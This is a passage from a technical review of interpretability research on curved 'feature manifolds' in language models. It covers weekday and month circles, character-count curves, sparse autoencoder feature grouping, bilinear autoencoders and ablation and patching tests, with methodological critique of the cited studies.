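In this construction, moving every vector one place around the circle is a linear operation, and it remains linear after the fast waves are removed. A single matrix can therefore slide the whole curve along itself, as the comparison of count and line width requires. The loops from the particle simulation ripple just as much but generally do not allow this. Finding out whether a model's own weights perform such a slide requires examining the weights, because a plot of centroids cannot show it.

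### Circles from word statistics alone

A curve can also be present in the full vectors and still have no function. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces several familiar shapes to how often words appear near each other. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together (relative to how common each is) depends mostly on the time between them, so the matrix of these associations is nearly circulant.

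Word embedding models such as word2vec, which assign each word a single vector, approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of that matrix, so the months should form a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that association falls off roughly exponentially with distance, and they used this to derive the whole curve. The wave with frequency k has an amplitude of √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), where σ sets how quickly the association fades. At high frequencies, the variance shrinks as 1/k², as in a random walk. The predictions matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model, with a closed loop for months and an open, rippled curve for historical years.

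Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from the Wikipedia matrix, which covers 25,000 words, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months still formed a circle in order (they left out "May" because it has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" preserve the circle because they are also tied to a season. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

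Word2vec's embeddings contain the circle even though word2vec is in effect a lookup table, with no later layers that could rotate the circle or do arithmetic on it. Finding a circle in a language model is therefore almost no evidence that the model computes with it. But the theory relies on fixed word statistics, which cannot explain why the months become more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

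### Checks that separate the cases

In the example of nearly unrelated weekdays, the plot shows a perfect circle, but in the full space, days on opposite sides are only 5% further apart than neighbours. On a true circle of seven, they would be 2.2 times as far apart. For longer sequences, the most informative comparisons are between points far apart in the sequence. On a random walk, the dot product of one centred point with the others falls steadily in both directions and changes sign at most once on each side, whereas on a packed, rippled curve it becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues report this second rise in the cosine similarities of the average activations (apparently in the full space), the probe weights and the dictionary features. The second rise is better evidence of real ripples than the helix in the plot.

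For the same reason, the eigenvalues beyond the plotted components help distinguish a low-dimensional curve from a random walk. A curve confined to six dimensions should have almost no variance in the seventh component, while a random walk has 1.2% of its variance there and a long tail in later components.

**Held-out data.** Tokens at neighbouring character counts often come from the same document and share its topic. With few documents, the average activations can therefore drift from one count to the next like a random walk. A researcher can guard against this by computing the components from half of the documents and projecting averages from the other half onto them, since drift specific to one half will not reappear in the other. This does not solve the more general problem, because if similarity really declines with distance between counts, new documents will give the same arch.

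**Shuffled labels.** Assigning the character counts to tokens at random makes all the averages nearly equal, and the curve disappears. This shows only that the activations vary with the count. Another test keeps the centroids fixed and calculates how likely their order is by chance. The centroids for the seven days of the week can be arranged around a loop in 360 distinct orders, ignoring starting point and direction. Calendar order is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the word statistics above also produce it.

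**Smooth random surrogates.** A stricter control is artificial data that are as smooth as the real data but otherwise random. In neuroscience, *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* compared rotations in simulated neurons with those in permuted data and in data matched to the original covariance. For centroids, one could generate many random walks with the observed step lengths and check whether the real curve closes up, rebounds or concentrates its variance more than the walks do. The surrogates should copy only the similarity of near neighbours, because the plot depends on G alone and a surrogate that copied all of G would reproduce the plot exactly.

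Gurnee and colleagues report no random-walk or shuffled-label control for the shape of their curve. Their evidence that the model uses the character count comes from interventions, whose effects a PCA artefact could not produce.

### Empty stretches between the averages

Drawing a line through centroids suggests that the points between them mean something. This is a mild assumption for character counts, which have 150 closely spaced values, but a large one for weekdays. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days and months they found sit in clusters at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon, with nothing along the edges.

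Their evidence for intermediate points is a plot of activations at layer 30 of Mistral 7B, projected onto the first two principal components of the plain day names. In the plot, "very early" and "very late" phrases moved activations towards the neighbouring days, and phrases with "morning" and "evening" behaved similarly.

The result suggests a continuous circle, but the activation might instead be a blend of two separate labels, since text about late Monday often goes on to mention Tuesday. A blend would lie on the straight line between the two days, while a continuous circle would put the point on the arc. Halfway between adjacent days, the line is at 90% of the circle's radius, so scatter in the activations could easily hide the difference. The continuity test also looked at a part of the network where the day token's circle no longer had much effect on the answer. Engels and colleagues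 could change the model's answers through that token only in earlier layers, because by layers 15 to 17 the model had copied the day to the final token.

### Shapes that random concepts share

Striking geometry can also come from how researchers preprocess the vectors. In one case, researchers took the vectors Gemma-2B uses to score possible next tokens and whitened them, which rescales them to have the same spread in every direction. In the whitened space, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and the researchers took this as a sign that the model encodes hierarchies of concepts.

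Whitening brings the token vectors closer to perpendicular to one another, so much of the pattern would appear for any grouping of them. If a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and g is their average, then g · a = 1/3 and g · g = 1/3, so g · (a − g) = 0. The group's average is therefore perpendicular to the difference between any member and the average, even if the members have nothing in common. Gemma-2B has more tokens than can be exactly perpendicular in its 2,048 dimensions, but the result still holds approximately because two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

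The same right angles appear when one replaces the animals with emotion words or categories of unrelated objects, or replaces the model's learned vectors with random numbers. Sadness and joy come out perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories also form triangles and higher-dimensional polytopes, as a few points in a high-dimensional space nearly always do.

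Nonsense categories are a good control for claims about angles, but too weak for claims about curves. Unrelated words in an arbitrary order would not form an arch, because adjacent words would not be expected to resemble each other. Even an uninformative arch would therefore look meaningful compared with this control. Curves should instead be compared with random data that also varies smoothly.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold at all?

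The term "feature manifold" assumes a smooth curve or surface, and software for fitting such shapes will return one whatever the data look like. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption directly on token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

Their test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, this count grows roughly as rᵈ, so plotting its logarithm against log r gives a roughly straight line with slope d. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53. A change in slope that is significant at the 0.001 level is evidence against a manifold. They also tested for a fiber bundle, a looser structure in which a smooth surface has extra dimensions attached at each point. For a fiber bundle, the slope can fall as r grows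 but cannot rise.

All four models tested (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) failed the manifold test at some tokens, and all but Pythia also failed the looser test. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could only begin a word. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, but their results differed markedly, so the irregularities depend on training as well as on the tokens.

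These results concern the whole vocabulary and are compatible with smooth curves for particular quantities. Two curves that cross form a shape that is not a manifold at the crossing, even if each curve is smooth. A word with two meanings could create such a crossing, and Robinson and colleagues suggest multiple meanings as a possible cause. Failing the test can also mean that the surface is smooth but bends more sharply than the test allows, and Gurnee and colleagues predict sharp bending from their packing argument. The results do undermine treating the entire space as one smooth surface on which any path between two tokens passes through meaningful points.

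## Grouping dictionary features that share a curve

Unlike averaging by value, a dictionary of features needs no labels, so it can reveal curves that nobody thought to look for. But a trained dictionary usually splits a curve into several features scattered among tens of thousands of others, and the researcher has to work out which ones belong together.

### Why a sparse autoencoder splits a curve

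A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), one for each dictionary feature, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1) and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

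‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises total feature strength, which drives most strengths to zero on any one input. Dictionaries are large. The one Engels and colleagues trained for Mistral 7B has 65,536 features, 16 times as many as the 4,096 numbers in an activation.

The penalty on strength explains the splitting. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Four directions at right angles (up, down, left and right) are enough to reach every point, even though strengths can't be negative. A point halfway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced directions, the largest total is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. The extra features don't reach any new points, but they lower the penalty, and each one fires on a shorter arc.

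Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained small autoencoders on such a circle. With two features, an autoencoder used both at every point and shifted the circle with the offset so that neither feature's strength had to be negative. With ten features, the directions spread out around the circle and only some features fired at each point. Rotating all the directions together by a few degrees works just as well, so two training runs can produce different features for the same circle.

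### Clustering features by direction

When many features finely tile a circle, neighbouring features point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues used this similarity to search for curves in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between feature directions and group similar ones. For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a network of similarities. Mistral's dictionary was too large for that. There they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8.
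2. Take one cluster, run many activations through the autoencoder, and set every feature outside the cluster to zero. The decoder then returns only the part of each activation that this cluster accounts for. Skip activations on which no feature in the cluster fires.
3. Run PCA on these partial reconstructions and look for a shape in the leading components.

They first tried the method on artificial data drawn from two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. The autoencoder had 64 features, and the clustering recovered both circles almost exactly.

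Inspection by eye of about 500 clusters in GPT-2 found the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a loop. Inspection of about 2,000 clusters in Mistral found the weekdays and months again, but no other cluster that was clearly irreducible. Mistral's loops also included "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

If the similarity cut-off is too low, all the features merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, every feature ends up alone. The cut-off used for Mistral, 0.5, corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so it would fail to group five features spaced evenly around a circle, which are 72 degrees apart. The method can only find curves that the dictionary covers with closely spaced features.

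### Two scores for irreducibility

Engels and colleagues also wanted a test that did not depend on someone recognising a circle in a plot, so they turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores for a cloud of points f in a plane.

The separability index checks whether the cloud is really two independent features:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Here a and b are the coordinates of the points along two perpendicular axes, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The minimum is over all rotations of the axes. They approximated it by trying 1,000 angles and estimating I at each from the number of points in each cell of a 40 × 40 grid. S is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent, and high for a circle, where no rotation does.

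The ε-mixture index checks whether the cloud is made of features that never occur together:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The equation v·f + c = 0 describes a line, and M is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around any such line. With ε = 0.1, the band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. If half the points lie along one axis and half along another, a band around either axis holds at least half of them. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, no band holds more than about 22%. A low M and a high S together suggest an irreducible feature.

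For each GPT-2 cluster, the researchers averaged the scores over several planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on), then ranked the 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M). The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. All three are in the top 3%, which suggests that the scores measure something relevant. But the researchers had already picked out these clusters by eye, so the ranking checked known circles and did not discover new ones. The ranking also depends on the rule for combining the scores. Under another rule they tried, the weekdays and years ranked 8th and 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

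Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable clusters. They suggested that they might have failed to understand some of the high-scoring ones, that most such features might need more than two dimensions, that the clustering might be too weak, or that there might simply not be many. (The weekday cluster, at least, is more than a pattern in a plot, since overwriting the day in the plane that clustering found in Mistral changes the model's answers.)

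The six-dimensional character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably have been hard to find this way, because both scores measure structure only in planes.

### Grouping features by what they respond to

A researcher who has a candidate quantity can find its features more directly. Gurnee and colleagues began with two features that fired on the same word of a prompt. One seemed to respond to counts of about 35 to 55 characters, and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. To find the others, they ran their rewrapped text through a dictionary of 10 million features and computed each feature's mean strength at every character count. They kept the ten features whose mean strength varied a lot between counts and rose and fell smoothly.

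For most counts, two of the ten features are active, with one weakening as the next strengthens. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, so those near the end of a line are less precise than those near the start.

To see how much of the curve these features capture, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation from the ten features alone, averaged the results by count, and plotted them in the same six-dimensional subspace as the original averages. The rebuilt curve follows the original closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions. Between two neighbouring directions, the decoder outputs a weighted sum of just those two, so the rebuilt point stays in the plane they span. When the next feature replaces one of them, the curve moves into a different plane, which produces a kink. Ten features can therefore closely approximate the 150 averages.

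This method doesn't depend on the features' directions, so it also works for coarse tilings. But it needs labelled text, and it relies on each feature's average response to one quantity, which hides any other condition on the feature's firing, such as the line width.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Fine tiling is one of several ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three by how many features cover the curve and how many fire at each point.

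In capture, a small fixed group of features serves as a coordinate system for the whole curve. Formally, there is a group S, no larger than the embedding dimension k, such that

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the curve,

where the sum runs only over features in S. The same few features fire everywhere on the curve, and their strengths change smoothly along it. In shattering, each feature covers its own short stretch, and only one or very few fire at any point. In dilution, a small group fires at each point, and the groups for neighbouring points overlap heavily. The total number of features is then much larger than k, often by a factor of ten, and several features do the same job in each region.

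For the weekdays, capture would mean that two features act as horizontal and vertical coordinates, and shattering would mean that each day has its own feature. Under dilution, several features would fire on "Tuesday", and some of them would also fire on "Monday" or "Wednesday". All three allow accurate reconstruction, so low reconstruction error doesn't show which one has occurred.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary captures a curve if the reconstruction is accurate, some k features span the curve's subspace, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11, or about 0.09, for a curve in six dimensions. A dictionary that tiles a curve finely breaks this condition because neighbouring features have much higher cosine similarities. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that searches for the best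 features for each activation, whereas a real encoder makes a single pass.

They tested the idea on artificial data built from known curves and surfaces. They made six versions of each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments) and placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a small amount of noise. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once.

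To measure capture, they picked features one at a time, each time choosing the feature whose direction explained the most remaining variance of a manifold, and then checked how much of the manifold the chosen features rebuilt. If k features rebuild nearly all of it, the autoencoder has captured it. As the number of features allowed to fire increased, the autoencoders went from shattering to capture, and then to dilution.

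The best limit on how many features can fire is less clear. The capture score peaked at about four, but the groups later recovered from firing patterns were cleanest at about 8 to 16. The higher range fits the definition better, because the shapes have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so capturing four of them at once should take about ten features.

The benchmark is also less crowded than a language model. The embedding dimensions of its 48 manifolds add up to 126, so they could all fit in 128 dimensions without overlapping. Researchers generally think language models store far more features than they have dimensions.

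For a realistic test, Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They used five types, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- The standard type penalises total strength.
- TopK lets only a fixed number of features fire on each token.
- BatchTopK sets that limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.
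- JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold below which it stays off.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups, so that the first part of the dictionary also works alone.

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis used only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations. The test prompts varied one quantity at a time, such as temperature, age, colour, weekday or year.

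None of the five types captured the curves compactly. As the researchers added features, the share of each curve they could rebuild kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the embedding dimension, then levelled off. The average result across curves and autoencoders was dilution. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an essay on the same work, one feature on the temperature curve is labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the far end, has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate for their parts of the curve, but they don't show that the two features belong to one scale.

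Most of the autoencoders learned some year features that carry information about the decade and others that fire on years with the same last digit. A search for features with a single smooth peak, like the counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would miss the ones that repeat every ten years.

Engels and colleagues left open why their 2024 search found so few curves. Llama 3.1 8B has curves for many more quantities than weekdays, months and years, so a shortage of curves is probably not the reason. But GPT-2 small is a different model and may well have fewer.

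### Grouping features that fire together

Similar directions are a poor guide to which features share a curve when the features are few or far apart. Two features that act as the coordinates of a captured circle may be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features by when they fire. (Engels and colleagues had also expected a large improvement from adding the overlap in firing to their cosine similarities.)

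Raw counts of joint firing are misleading, because a feature that fires on nearly everything will fire alongside every other feature. To correct for this, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They reduced each feature to a switch, with sᵢ = +1 if feature i fires on a token and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of switches a probability:

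p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. After accounting for these overall rates and the other features, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to.

With only two features, the coupling has a simple formula:

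J = ¼ ln( P₊₊P₋₋ / P₊₋P₋₊ )

P₊₊ is the share of tokens on which both features fire, P₋₋ is the share on which neither fires, and the other two are the shares on which only one fires. Suppose each feature fires on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, both fire on 1% of tokens and J is 0. If both fire on 5%, J is about 0.71. If both fire on only 0.1%, J is about −0.63.

With more than two features, the coupling between two of them is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. If features A and B each tend to fire with feature C but have no other connection, they will be correlated, but their coupling will be zero.

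An exact fit would require a sum over every possible firing pattern, and n features have 2ⁿ of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead chose the couplings that best predict whether each feature fires from whether the others do, which amounts to a set of linked logistic regressions. They then looked for groups of strongly coupled features, ignoring the sign of the coupling because features that shatter a curve exclude each other but still belong in the same group. They kept a group only if a few principal components accounted for most of the variation in its feature strengths.

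Once the features are grouped, the signs of the couplings J show how the dictionary has represented the curve. Bhalla and colleagues average the sign of J over all pairs in a group. The average is close to +1 under capture, where all the features fire together, and close to −1 under shattering. Under dilution, positive and negative couplings mix and the average is near zero. Groups are also hardest to detect under dilution, which is what they found in Llama.

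The Ising model removes indirect associations but not every misleading one. If two unrelated topics often appear together in text, their features can have a strong direct coupling. The check on principal components should remove some of these groups, but it can't remove all of them, because a few unrelated features also vary in only a few dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity between features: the cosine similarity of their directions, the probability that one fires given that the other does, the correlation between their activation strengths, and pointwise mutual information (how much more often they fire together than chance would predict). The researchers took the top three features for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature) and checked whether each measure rated features of the same manifold as more similar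 than features of different manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

This was a very small test. Nine features make 36 pairs, only nine of which are pairs from the same manifold, and the researchers judged the result from the pattern in a plot. The test also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional probability, which is much simpler to compute.

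The choice of features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues picked the top three features as they did in their capture test, each new feature had to explain variance that the earlier ones had missed, which favours features that point in different directions. Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays by cosine similarity in two models, using whole clusters rather than just three features. The comparison still shows that features of one manifold can point in quite different directions, so a search by direction will miss some of them.

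They also compared ways to visualise a group's shape. For weekdays and colours, they projected the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's three directions. This matched the true shape better than using the feature strengths as coordinates, and better than plotting the partial reconstruction, as Engels and colleagues did. A group can therefore help locate a subspace even if its features describe positions within it badly.

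Bhalla and colleagues ran the whole procedure on a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama and recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. They also found a group they had not been looking for, whose features respond to measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They interpret it as a manifold for degrees of uncertainty.

Averaging by value would have missed this group. But the only evidence that it forms a curve is a plot, and overlapping features tend to produce curves in principal components anyway. Bhalla and colleagues steered the model between centroids for temperature, colour and several other quantities, but report no steering test for uncertainty. A sensible next step would be to write sentences describing graded amounts of measurement error and check whether their activations follow the same order.

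Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable". Many features respond to more than one thing, which blurs the firing patterns, and no grouping can be better than the tiling underneath it. They consider grouping the best method available until researchers build dictionaries whose basic units are curves and surfaces.

### Whether larger dictionaries waste features on curves

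If adding features to a common curve always lowers the penalty a little, the extra features in a larger dictionary might all go to tiling common curves more finely, leaving rarer concepts without features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when this would happen.

They treat training as dividing N dictionary features among the concepts in the data. Concept i appears with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ features, which leaves a loss of L(nᵢ). The best allocation minimises Σ pᵢL(nᵢ). If every concept is either present or absent, each needs only one feature, so the dictionary covers the N most common concepts.

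A dictionary can keep assigning more features to the same curve. Suppose that the loss on a curve falls as n^(−β) when it has n features, and that the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)). In the best allocation, adding a feature to any concept reduces the total loss by the same amount, so the number of features for concept i, nᵢ, is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). The number of concepts found then grows in proportion to the dictionary size N if β is greater than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many concepts.

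A single curve can take up most of a dictionary's features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common concept was a curve, with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β. Of 100 million dictionary features, about 97 million went to that curve, and the rest represented 3 million other concepts.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real curves. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured β at about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. When they let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d features for a manifold in d dimensions, probably one for each direction along each axis. Features in language models also vary in intensity, as the cone-shaped weekday cluster in GPT-2 shows, so Michaud and colleagues think this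 is probably the strongest argument that the problem is not serious.

Their estimate of α is less reliable. They plotted how often each feature fires against its rank in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, and they suggest α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative (−0.43 and −0.26). A negative α would rule out wasteful scaling for any positive β. They also warn that the firing rates of dictionary features may not match the frequencies of concepts, especially if several features tile one curve.

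A very fine tiling should also leave many features with nearly identical directions. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Michaud and colleagues found that nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions, but few were extremely close. Some of the autoencoders had between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they examined closely, each of those neighbours had stopped firing, so the pairs were not part of a tiling. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste features on tiling as they grow.

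Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the counting features covered very similar ranges in each, with the ranges gradually widening towards the end of the line. They suggest that the start of the line anchors this tiling. Weekdays lie on a circle, which has no such fixed point, so the result may not hold for them.

Gurnee and colleagues did see some splitting, such as the three features that cover the same counts but respond to different line widths. These features distinguish a second quantity and do not divide the count into finer ranges. The researchers conclude that the wasteful behaviour does not occur in this setting.

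The number of counting features is also close to what Michaud and colleagues' experiments suggest. For a manifold in six dimensions, the number of features should level off at about 12, and the character count has ten. But those ten fire one after another along the line, rather than as opposite pairs along six axes, so the simple model may get the number roughly right for the wrong reason.

### Dictionaries built for curved features

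Another approach is to change the dictionary so that one feature can cover a whole curve. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace the usual feature, which measures how far an activation reaches along one direction, with a product of two such measurements, (l·x)(r·x). A sum of these products is a quadratic function of the activation. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, for example, the function

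(w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

is the squared distance from the origin within the plane of w₁ and w₂. It has the same value all the way around a circle in that plane, so one quadratic feature can respond equally to every weekday. The strength of the feature then reveals that some weekday is present but not which one. To find out which, the researcher projects the activation onto the plane.

An autoencoder of this kind rebuilds the products of all pairs of coordinates of x instead of x itself. A researcher can find its features' subspaces from their weights and needs activations only to see the shape inside each subspace. Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and an off-centre triangle for different senses of "new". Other subspaces held clusters or straight lines. Because x and −x give identical products, the autoencoder can't distinguish a direction from its opposite.

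Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, applied a revised version to the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. Features that combine a few squared directions gave a lower reconstruction error than features limited to one, and features with no limit gave the lowest. They take this as evidence that multi-dimensional structure is common. More flexible features should reconstruct better anyway, so the error alone is weak evidence for curves. Most of the unlimited features spread across very many dimensions, which makes them hard to interpret, whereas five dimensions captured most of the features built from a few directions.

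The comparison between training runs is more informative. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, but the subspace they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that, in ordinary dictionaries for Llama, feature directions matched poorly between different types of autoencoder, but the patterns of firing along a given manifold matched well. Both results suggest that researchers should trust the subspace or shape that a group of features describes more than any single feature in the group.

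Neither of the bilinear autoencoder studies tested whether the model uses the subspaces they found. Dooms and colleagues name ablation as the most fruitful next step.

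## Removing the subspace and overwriting the value

Researchers test whether a model needs a curve by changing activations during a run and measuring the effect on the output. They either remove the subspace that holds the curve or write a different value into it.

### Ablation and patching

Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, such as the leading principal components of the centroids. The part of an activation h that lies inside the subspace is then UUᵀh. Ablation removes this part:

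h′ = h − UUᵀh

Subtracting UUᵀh from the activation h sets its component in the subspace to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for the model, so researchers often replace the component with its average instead, using h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average activation.

Patching replaces the part with its counterpart from another run:

h′ = h + UUᵀ(hₛ − h)

Here hₛ is the activation at the same layer and token position on a source prompt, for example one that contains "Thursday" where the original has "Monday".

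Ablation tests whether the model needs the subspace, and patching tests whether overwriting the value in the subspace is enough to change the answer. The results can differ. If the model holds the same information in two places, removing one copy may not change the answer, even though overwriting that copy would.

### Deleting and rewriting the character count

Gurnee and colleagues removed a counting subspace from Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting the top principal components of the character-count centroids to zero at a single early layer. They measured the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the counting subspace had a large effect on loss only where the next token was a line break.

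Removing a random subspace is a weak control because it barely changes the activation. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so six random directions hold on average about 0.17% of an activation's squared length. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the activation, but one that carries different information. The comparison between tokens is better evidence, because general damage to the model would also raise the loss on ordinary words.

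A subspace may also carry other features. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so removing six directions also removes a little of every feature that overlaps with them. Gurnee and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the counting subspace is active on most tokens, which makes it a poor place to store anything else, since features can share directions with little interference only if they rarely occur together. The small effect on ordinary words supports this reply but does not rule out a second feature that also matters only for line breaks, such as the line width.

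To test individual values, they edited one prompt. Its lines are up to 50 characters long, and the unfinished last line ends in "also called" at a count of 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more characters including the space, which is one too many, so the model predicts a line break. They replaced the centroid for 42 with the centroid for another count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They repeated this for a range of counts, each time at three adjacent early layers. Dictionary features for position fire on both of the last two tokens, so they edited both, giving "also" a count 6 lower than "called" to keep the two consistent. They tested one edit in the full space and another that changed only the six-dimensional part, UUᵀ(μ_c − μ₄₂). The six-dimensional edit was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

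This method keeps everything that distinguishes the token from other tokens with the same count, so the edited activation stays fairly typical. But the six-dimensional version is nearly the same intervention as the full one, because those six components account for 95% of the variance among the centroids. A centroid also includes whatever else varies with the count. The centroid for 140, for example, comes only from wide text, so writing it in may change the line width that the model infers.

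### A U-shaped curve that GPT-2 can do without

In an earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found an orderly curve whose removal made little difference. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any number above 32 can sensibly complete. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to later years minus the total it gave to the start year and earlier ones, and the average score was 81.7%.

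They then ran PCA on activations from 97 sentences, one for each start year from 02 to 98. At the input to the late layers that make the comparison, the years lay in order along a curve that Engels and colleagues describe as a U. PCA produces this arch whenever neighbouring values have similar activations. The vectors that GPT-2 looks up for each year token before its first layer already had a similar order.

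When Hanna and colleagues ablated the components that PCA had found, performance changed very little. They also removed all the start-year information that a linear probe could extract from the attention heads' outputs, and the score fell only to 64.7%. They write that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally", and Engels and colleagues later cited the U-shape as a non-causal representation.

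The evidence doesn't support that strong a conclusion, partly because a model that always answered 99 would score 100%. Hanna and colleagues had introduced another measure to catch this, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. But they report only the main score for the erasure, so the drop of 17 points may understate how much the model lost.

The late layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot extract. The study did not test whether writing a different year into the curve changes the answer to match. The ablations suggest that GPT-2 can do most of the task without the U-shape, but they don't show whether it uses the U-shape when it is present.

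### Writing another weekday onto the circle

Engels and colleagues overwrote the value directly. They used 49 prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven starting days and seven durations, and 144 similar prompts for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

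The intervention has two steps. They first fitted what they call a circular probe at the token for the starting day:

1. Reduce each activation x to its top five principal components, Wx.
2. Find the 2 × 5 matrix P that brings PWx as close as possible to circle(α), the day's point on the unit circle, by minimising Σ ‖PWx − circle(α)‖².

To write in a new day α′, they replaced the activation with

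x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, converts a point in the plane back into five components. (The paper's printed formula omits PW before the last x̄, but the dimensions match only if it is included.) Applying the probe to x* gives exactly the new day's point. The part of x* outside the plane is the same for every prompt.

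The new point comes from the formula for a circle, so the experiment uses no activations from a prompt that contains the new day. Each weekday prompt gets six interventions, one for each other day, and each month prompt gets eleven, for totals of 294 and 1,584. The totals include interventions on prompts that the model had answered wrongly.

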